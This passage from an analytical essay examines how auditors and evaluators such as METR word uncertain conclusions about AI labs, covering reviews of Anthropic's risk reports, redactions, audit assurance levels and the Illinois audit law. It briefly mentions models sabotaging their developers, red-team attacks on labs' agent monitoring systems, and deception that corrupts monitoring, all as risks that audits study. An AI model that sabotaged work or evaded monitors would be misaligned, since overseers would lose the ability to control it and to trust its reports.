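The meaning of a word also shifts with the severity of the event it describes. Some avalanche forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high, and so call it "likely". The climate panel warns its authors that readers may adjust their interpretation of a phrase to the size of the consequences. The direction of the adjustment is harder to predict, because a reader might raise the odds, reasoning that nobody would mention a remote disaster without cause, or lower them, assuming the author is alarmist. An auditor who calls both a missed filing deadline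 and a possible attack on a hospital "unlikely" can't count on readers to attach the same odds to both.

### The case against numbers

One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The objection is reasonable, because the 24% in the Californian case depends on several guesses, and a different auditor might have arrived at 15% or 35%. But "unlikely" depends on the same guesses and hides them. An auditor can write "about 25%, and plausibly anywhere from 15% to 35%", which is less precise than 24% but much more informative than "unlikely".

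Some intelligence agencies have tried using numbers to express uncertainty. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976 to put percentages in two of its main series of reports, according to a history published by the CIA. Between 2004 and 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added scores out of ten to its verbal judgements, so that "very unlikely" might appear with "1/10" beside it. Wintle and colleagues recount that staff resisted at first, partly because percentages might look scientifically calculated. Staff got used to the numbers, and the head of the trial reported that the unit paid more attention to its judgements as a result.

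Legal exposure is probably the main reason why auditors would refuse to give percentages. A court in an ordinary civil case asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A reported 55% chance of non-compliance would therefore help the company's opponent, and 45% would help the company, while "compliance concern" would not help either side much. The worry is real, and fear of liability may already have led platform auditors to withhold conclusions. But withholding percentages protects the auditor at the reader's expense. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* uses the courts' standard to argue the opposite, that the climate panel should routinely use "more likely than not" because courts and policymakers can act on it.

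A further objection is that nobody will ever learn whether many of the estimates were right. Some suspicions about biological weapons have stayed open for more than thirty years, and a probability for one of them can't be scored. However, vague words can't be scored even when the truth comes out, as happened with the "probable" violations of the 1980s. ODNI treats clarity as part of accuracy because reviewers can judge a forecast later only if they know what it meant.

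Vague wording also leaves out information that decision-makers need. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) write that vague assessments of probability are "both common and deliberate" in national security. Their example is General Stanley McChrystal's report on sending more American troops to Afghanistan. Even if the extra troops offered the best chance of success, McChrystal did not explicitly address whether they raised that chance enough to justify the cost.

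### Who gains from vague words

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, tested whether people choose vague language when they have something to gain from it. In their first experiment, 500 people learned the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and each sent a message to a partner who had to guess that chance. Senders who earned more if the partner guessed accurately chose words over a number 14% of the time. Senders who earned more if the partner guessed high, or if the partner guessed low, chose words 25 percentage points more often.

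Partners of senders who wanted a high guess gave answers 22.7 points higher than partners of senders who wanted a low one, and partners who were told about the sender's incentive did not correct for it enough. In a second experiment, academic researchers reported study results to government policymakers. Researchers with an incentive to make the results look large chose words 29 points more often.

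An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays is in a similar position, though with a professional reputation to protect. When senders with a motive to mislead had to send a number, about three quarters exaggerated by no more than three points. Requiring a number therefore limits exaggeration by authors with a motive to mislead, as well as informing the reader.

A range restrains an author less than a single number does. In another version of the ball experiment, senders could choose between a single number and a ten-point range, and those paid to persuade picked the range 30 percentage points more often. The bracketed format that did best with readers has this weakness. "Likely (55–80%)" fits both an auditor who believes 56% and one who believes 79%, and a company's auditor may prefer not to say which. Printing the auditor's own best estimate next to the word would fix most of this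 problem.

### Do numbers cost credibility?

Stating doubt in any form makes a claim look less certain, as it should. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) reports an experiment with about 1,100 people, in which readers rated a statistic as more uncertain when the text mentioned its uncertainty, in either words or numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) reports that, across several countries, words increased the impression of uncertainty about twice as much as numbers did, though the size of the effect varied by country. An auditor who uses words instead of numbers to avoid sounding unsure may therefore sound less sure.

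Collins and Mandel tested how credible people found forecasters once the outcome was known. Earlier research had suggested that using numbers helps a forecaster's reputation. Collins and Mandel found that numbers did help when a forecaster had given an event a low probability and turned out to be wrong. When a low-probability forecast turned out to be right, words helped more, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference.

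These findings come from forecasts rather than audits, and the participants had no money or safety at stake. But numbers helped in the situation auditors have most reason to fear, when they report that a breach is unlikely and one later comes to light. An auditor who wrote "about 10%" would at least have told readers that a breach could happen.

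## How do outside reviewers of AI labs word their conclusions now?

Outside reviewers of frontier AI developers usually judge how serious a risk is, measure what a model can do, or state whether they believe the developer's account. They rarely report on compliance. They have no common scale for uncertainty, so they express doubt in ordinary prose and sometimes in numbers.

The fullest set of examples comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Developers therefore can't influence METR through fees, the way the Gujarat factories could influence their auditors. But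 they still decide what METR sees, and have often had a say in what it publishes.

### Five reviews of one company

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of these reports or sections of them between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Review | Subject | What METR could see | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
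| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | Parts of Anthropic's report |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Five passages of Anthropic's report |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report, plus some internal evidence from other joint work | None that Anthropic asked METR to comment on |
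| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version only | None in METR's review |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private version and extensive internal data | METR describes those that affected its conclusions |

The last column covers both Anthropic's redactions to its own report, which hide part of the company's argument from readers, and its redactions to METR's review, which hide part of the check on that argument.

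The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). The pilot report had concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. It gave no number, so one reader could take the phrase to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million. METR explains that Anthropic also meant the conclusion to apply to future models within a stated scope. METR saw several rounds of drafts and could comment on the redactions. It thought the exercise came much closer to the rigorous outside scrutiny it hoped for, but warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

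By March 2026 METR was sorting its comments under headings such as "adequacy of information" and "analytical rigor", which separate whether the company supplied enough evidence from whether it reasoned well from that evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its two reviews differed. It also promised to update its review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. Auditors of safety frameworks will need to do the same, because companies revise those too.

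METR (2026) was much harsher in May about Anthropic's claims on automated research (the use of AI to do AI research), writing that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. If all 16 people in a random sample answer "no", as many as 17% of the whole staff could still answer "yes" at the 95% confidence level (because $0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$).

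METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it. METR had seen internal evidence from other work with the company and tried to mark where this informed its view. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

This split verdict could produce either result in a compliance audit. METR's view favours Anthropic if the company promised to keep the risk low, but it is close to an adverse finding if the company promised to publish an argument that shows the risk is low. METR did not have to choose between these promises because it was reviewing an argument, but an auditor would have to state which one it was testing.

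The October review was the most limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed it up as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. That disclosure helps readers judge this review, but the veto affects the whole series because readers would probably never hear of a blocked review.

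### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The November review went back to automated research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

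Anthropic was less definite in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

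Both phrases are true of 1.97. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 0.03, so "not yet" implied more precision than Anthropic had and left out its doubt.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July. It also called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had used the same word in private, so the two may have disagreed less about the facts than about what to tell the public. "Plausible" is about as weak as the State Department's "reason to believe", and it also has no number attached, so it could describe a 15% chance or a 50% one.

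### How sure was METR that progress had doubled?

METR published its own assessment on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training and computing data, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* give the main conclusions and the doubts attached to them:

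| Question | METR's answer | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks than between March 2024 and October 2025? | About 2 times | Could be 1.3 to 3 times |
| How much faster are their scores rising on Anthropic's index of benchmarks? | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much of the present speed-up comes from using AI? | About 80% | Very uncertain; no range given |
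| Did faster growth in computing power cause it? | No | "Confident" |
| Will anything block further progress in the next 12 months? | No sign of a significant obstacle | Not confident; METR's understanding changed several times |

This is better reporting of uncertainty than almost anything in arms control or platform auditing. METR gave a separate level of confidence for each answer, so a reader can be fairly sure that computing power was not the cause while treating the 80% as a guess. METR also explained its doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

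This evidence doesn't establish whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of two. If the confidence interval on the index is read as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is between 40% and 50%. The broader estimate, 2 with a range of 1.3 to 3, makes the chance about even. More data would narrow the range, but only a clearer policy could remove the doubt about the baseline, because "two years of progress" is ambiguous until the company specifies which two years. If a normal period of progress is 20% faster than the one METR used for comparison, the 1.9 becomes $1.9/1.2 \approx 1.6$, well short of the threshold.

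Anthropic employees gave a far higher figure, estimating in informal polls on the company's messaging system that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Both reasons are fair, and without METR's comment the figure would give readers a very different impression.

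NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also disagreed to some extent. According to Brinsa's article, "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the pace had about doubled. Readers learned less than that about the 1951 Yugoslavia estimate, though it would have helped to know how many METR staff disagreed and by how much.

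### What the redactions did

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR opens the report by saying that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose these removals. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

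METR's review is more like the State Department's secret annexes than an accountant's disclaimer, because METR saw the evidence and only the public could not. As with the annexes, outsiders have to trust the reviewer, and Infobae reports that METR admitted they have to do so more than is ideal.

The redactions also skew the published evidence, because Anthropic removed material that METR found especially persuasive and left the benchmark scores and staff polls. A reader who tries to reach the 80% figure from the published text may end up much less sure than METR, or equally sure for poor reasons. The full file might not have persuaded everyone either, since METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. METR could have given a second estimate based only on the public evidence.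 The gap between the two estimates would have shown how much of the conclusion readers had to take on trust, without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The second reason is serious, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and readers cannot tell which passages it removed for safety and which for business.

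### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Five days later, in an amended filing for that share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up.

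Anthropic expects the speed-up but does not claim to have observed it. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After reading the report and the policy, Cotra thought it "looks like" the threshold "has already been crossed".

Evidence about conduct can, at least in principle, settle whether a past breach occurred, but no such evidence exists for an expected speed-up because it hasn't happened yet. The State Department avoids this problem by making no findings that relate solely to future compliance. An auditor of Anthropic's policy can't do the same, because an expected speed-up is itself a trigger under the policy.

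The auditor can instead treat the forecast as a past event. What a company expected on a given date is a fact, and its internal estimates, planning documents and emails are evidence of it. The auditor could then find that on 10 November Anthropic expected a twofold speed-up, and that this was reasonable given what it knew. Later events would not make that finding wrong. If the company put the chance of passing the threshold within six months at 60% and then did not pass it in that time, that miss alone would not show that it was wrong to invoke the threshold.

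It is harder to say when the expectation began. Anthropic's private report in August called it plausible that the company already exceeded two, and its models were improving ever faster, so it may have had good reason by then to expect that it would. Against that, Anthropic thought its indicator was more likely to be too high than too low. An auditor couldn't say much more unless the policy specified a probability and a time limit, so that it was clear, for example, whether a company "expects" something it thinks 40% likely within a year. There is a similar doubt about "discovering" an incident in the invented Californian case, and in both cases the date determines when the company's duties began.

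Rodriguez writes that Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. If so, crossing the threshold would break a promise only if those protections were not in place, and an auditor would need to inspect them separately. METR's main conclusions in November concern the speed of progress and the level of risk, so they don't establish the state of the protections.

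The date also has some legal weight. The safety policy is voluntary, but a materially false statement in a securities filing can break the law.

### Test results and letter grades

METR has also used other formats. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might run out of control. The report covers a stated period, 16 February to 16 March 2026, which a compliance finding also needs. But it measures risk rather than compliance, so a company could do well on it while breaking its own framework, or badly while following it fully.

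METR staff have also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system in early 2026, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These findings about internal controls are closer to audit findings than risk estimates are, because an engineer can check whether a particular weakness exists. They become compliance findings only if the company had promised that the control would work.

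Government institutes mostly measure capabilities. In November 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The British institute had said in 2023 that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. The test results help to estimate risk, but they don't show whether the developer followed its procedures.

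Developers also publish short summaries of outside tests in their own model documentation, as OpenAI did with the security company Irregular's results for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR publishes its own summaries, including one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Such test results can settle a compliance question when the framework has a matching threshold. Usually the match is loose, as with the mixed test results for GPT-5.3-Codex and the "long-range autonomy" in OpenAI's framework.

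The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gives AI companies letter grades. A panel of experts assigns them using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The grades are easy to understand and put pressure on companies that score poorly, but they combine how much a company promised, how well it performed and how much it disclosed. A company that promised a lot and broke one promise could still outrank one that had promised nothing. The grades also have no margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether a C+ is meaningfully better than a C.

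### How much of this is evidence about compliance?

The November review comes closest to a compliance finding. According to Boston 25 News, METR wrote that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had read the private version, and its judgement of specific published words could matter under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance. But an auditor would first have to settle whether the passage was a statement about compliance and whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading or merely unhelpful, and METR's sentence doesn't address either question.

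Most of the reviews are less direct evidence. They give a reader good reason to believe, or to doubt, an argument that Anthropic chose to make. They do not cover promises that the company left out of its risk reports or incidents that its documents omit. METR's warning about developers who try to game a review applies most strongly to these gaps. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to do this, and the company invited much of the scrutiny, but the reviews cannot establish its good faith because they depend on it.

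Access has improved since then. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly like those of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. Their reviews of incidents and safety practices could include compliance findings, especially since the evaluators will be able to look for things the company has not thought to mention.

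McCandlish says that the November assessment was separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing and training as examples of what the company cannot publish. Much of the evidence about why Anthropic's models are improving faster presumably falls into those categories, so METR may again have to ask readers to take its word.

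## What would proposed and legally required audits of AI labs report?

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly test arguments that the company chose to make. A compliance audit instead checks whether a company followed a set of rules, which may be its own promises or the law. Researchers have published two detailed proposals for such audits of frontier AI developers, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require them.

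### Voluntary compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The paper calls this a "compliance review" and reserves "audit" for more formal checks, usually of whether a company complies with the law. A separate "adequacy review" would assess whether the framework is good enough to keep the risk low. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass a compliance review easily.

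Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rate high on compliance experience and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. Firms that test AI models, such as METR, rate high on that knowledge but low on compliance experience. Because no kind of firm rates high on both, they suggest that an accounting firm lead the review, with an evaluation firm as a subcontractor.

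They sort the evidence into four tiers. The last column below shows how the tiers apply to the invented Californian case, in which a company may have reported an incident late.

| Tier | Examples | What it would add in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by managers | Who was responsible for reporting incidents |
| Procedural | Internal reports, process documents, approval emails | The reporting procedure and the company's own timeline |
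| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, walkthroughs | The engineer's memory of 3 March |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, test results, access to models | The alert log, if the company had kept it |

A company that wants a cheap review with little risk of leaks could offer only the structural tier, which Homewood and colleagues call the "minimalist" option. They concede that such a review gives limited assurance. In the invented case, it would show who should have filed the report but not when the company learned of the incident.

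The reviewer also needs criteria to measure the company against. The simplest option is to use the text of the framework. Alternatively, the company or a hired firm can translate each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe, accurate after release. Its controls could include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and notes any deviations and uncertainty. Another option is to grade each process on a five-level maturity scale, from "reactive" to "optimized". The company complies if it reaches a target level, often the third.

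Controls remove much of the legal uncertainty, because it is usually clear whether a company has taken a specific step, such as naming two people. But someone has to decide beforehand what each commitment means. If the company decides, the reviewer may end up testing the company against its own lenient reading, as Facebook's auditors did.

For reviews against the plain text, Homewood and colleagues say a reviewer can grade a commitment as pass or fail, by degree of compliance (such as "partially-compliant"), or by degree of confidence that the company complied, from "not at all confident" to "fully confident". They note that the confidence scale is uncommon, and they don't recommend one option over the others.

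Partial compliance is easy to confuse with uncertainty about full compliance. If a company promised five controls and implemented four, the reviewer can be certain that it partly complied. If the company says it implemented all five but the records of the fifth are missing, the reviewer may be 70% confident that it fully complied.

Reviewers may also declare that they cannot determine compliance. Homewood and colleagues mainly have in mind commitments too vague to test, whereas accountants issue a disclaimer when they lack evidence. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer wording, which would help readers tell whether the problem is vague wording or missing evidence.

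A company could publish nothing about a review, only a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned follow-up. Homewood and colleagues describe a middle option in which the public learns only the overall result, while large customers, industry bodies and governments receive a summary. The EU platform audits show that an overall result conveys little by itself. Under their more comprehensive option, the summary is public, and Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write it to limit bias.

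The company also decides what happens after a bad result. It could commit beforehand to delaying a release until it complies in "key areas". But Homewood and colleagues let the company decide where it falls short by choosing which findings it agrees with, so it could reject the ones that would hurt it most.

### Four levels of checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine whole companies against the law, the companies' own policies and industry best practice. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits. He and four of the other contributors also worked on the 2025 proposal, so the two papers aren't independent opinions.

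Their main contribution to reporting is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes all the access the auditor has at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Example of a claim it supports | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
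| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, past incidents, staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's test results, and the company followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any system, process or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
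| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure; facilities, at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Auditors trust the company less at each higher level. At AAL-1, an auditor runs its own tests and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use. At AAL-3, it watches the company make major decisions and accounts for the company's computing power to see whether a hidden model could exist. The AAL-4 methods come from arms control. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the hardware for tampering, and others attack the verification system to see whether it can be fooled.

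Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the most advanced developers could be, for example, companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels possibly several million dollars a year.

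The January 2026 paper on the AAL scale predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. It counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic this autumn looks closer to AAL-2 in length and access, though it examined the pace of research and not the company's safety practices as a whole. METR has some interest in the scale, because its staff contributed to the paper and it would be an obvious candidate to carry out such audits.

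The levels grade the audit rather than the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If a company advertised itself as "AAL-3 audited", the public would learn how thoroughly it had been checked but would still need to know what the auditor found.

An audit's assurance level matters most when the auditor finds no breach. As with nuclear inspections, a clean result is only as reassuring as the search was thorough, so a clean AAL-1 audit should reassure readers much less than a clean AAL-3 audit. But a shallow audit can still prove a breach. For example, anyone can confirm that OpenAI left risk tiers out of its system cards by reading them. Brundage and colleagues define the level as the auditor's confidence in its conclusions. That definition works for most clean findings, but a low level would understate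 the confidence in a breach this easy to confirm.

A single level also covers the whole audit, although the auditor's access may vary. An auditor might have read every safety document but seen no records of computing use, and so be able to judge some commitments much better than others.

The paper is better at explaining how a true finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes "abstraction errors" and describe four. An auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer describes the current system. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The public product may be secure while the model weights behind it are easy to steal. The first two errors are the most relevant to compliance because a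 promise usually covers all of a company's models for as long as it is in force.

They therefore want each finding to state the model version, safety settings and other conditions it depends on, and to expire or be reviewed when those conditions change. The audit report should also give its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them (including refused access), the assurance level, the conclusions with the auditor's reservations, and the reasoning. They propose no scale for the conclusions. Their sample overall conclusion, that the auditor agrees the company's models currently pose a low risk, resembles METR's conclusion and doesn't address compliance.

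If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but under that standard an accountant who can't get the evidence only qualifies the opinion, disclaims it or resigns. An unjustified refusal is a reasonable ground for suspicion, provided the auditor reports the suspicion as an inference and not as proof of a breach.

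### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers above the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

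The audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and not mislead the public about these matters. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor who follows the text would therefore not have to test whether a company reported an incident on time, although the audit could cover this if the company's framework makes a promise about reporting. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations", which is broader than the text.

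The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. But the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Without notes, an auditor would struggle to show later what a finding was based on. The Act doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or tests of the models, so auditors may have to argue that they need them.

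The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and must describe and explain any "material deviations", with recommendations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed, disclose any conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The Act does not prescribe grades or define "substantially" or "material". Suppose that a company kept 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework but broke the one on protecting its model weights. Its auditor could write that it had substantially complied, with one material deviation, much as an accountant qualifies an opinion. Another auditor might conclude that the company had not substantially complied, because the commitment it broke was so important. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a single negative conclusion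 makes the overall opinion negative, so an auditor would not have this choice.

Both terms concern severity. The Act gives no guidance on how auditors should report a breach they think is 40% likely, or a case where they could not get the evidence. Since it requires only a description, auditors can report such cases in graded form, which the EU's three fixed conclusions do not allow.

The Act also does not state a level of assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that American accountants normally use for audits of company accounts, where the level is reasonable assurance. A court might read the same level into the Act, or might decide that the phrase requires only professional care. The Act does not say which months the audit must cover, either. The first reports may therefore differ in their level of assurance and the months they cover,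 and readers will have to look for both in the section on method.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version and a high-level summary. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The state also receives the redacted version. It can request access to the report, but the same redactions apply, so the Attorney General may know no more than the public about a redacted finding.

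Under the Act, the company writes the summary. The ban on misleading statements about compliance offers some protection against an overly favorable one. Brundage and colleagues suggest having the auditor attest that such a summary is fair, which would be a useful addition.

An adverse finding has no automatic consequence under the Act, which doesn't require the company to fix the problem or delay a release. If the company fails to follow its framework or to have the audit done, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which is up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. An audit report that describes a material deviation would be strong evidence in such a case, so the company has a reason to prefer an auditor with a high threshold for "material".

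A company may not need the Illinois audit if a federal rule replaces it. Illinois can designate federal rules with audit requirements at least as strict as its own, and a developer that declares it will follow those rules counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it follows them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 and cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), could be a source of such rules. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

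### The EU's code and ISO certificates

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires less outside checking of compliance than Illinois does. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the code puts no direct obligation on an outside assurance provider. A company that signs must decide who will assess its handling of systemic risk, and it can choose its own staff. It must document that choice and have the results reported to its board.

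Outsiders serve mainly as testers. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), under the code, developers of models with systemic risk should give outside evaluators free access for testing. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing audit rules, lists independent model evaluations and security reviews among the contents of the report a company prepares on each model. These tests may reveal a dangerous capability or a weak defence, but the testers don't state whether the company followed the code.

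Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, produces compliance findings. The certifier checks whether the organisation has the policies, risk assessments and reviews that the standard requires, and grades each failure, or "nonconformity", as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the rules for certifiers, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results.

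For example, a company might have to assess the risks of every new AI system. If it skipped one assessment out of forty, the certifier would probably record a minor nonconformity. If it had stopped doing assessments altogether, the nonconformity would be major. The certifier is equally sure of the facts in both cases, so the grades express severity.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows for doubt in one place, a note that a nonconformity may count as major if there is significant doubt that effective process control is in place. So "major" can mean that the certifier found a serious failure, or that it found a failure and can't tell how far the problem extends. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can also add up to a major one if they show that the whole process is failing.

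Unlike the Illinois Act, the rulebook gives each grade a consequence. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the organisation's plan to correct it. The organisation can see from the grades what to fix first, but the public usually sees only the certificate. An ISO certificate covers the management system, so it doesn't show that a particular model is safe or that the company kept the promises in its safety framework, unless the certifier happened to test them.

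### Objections and replies

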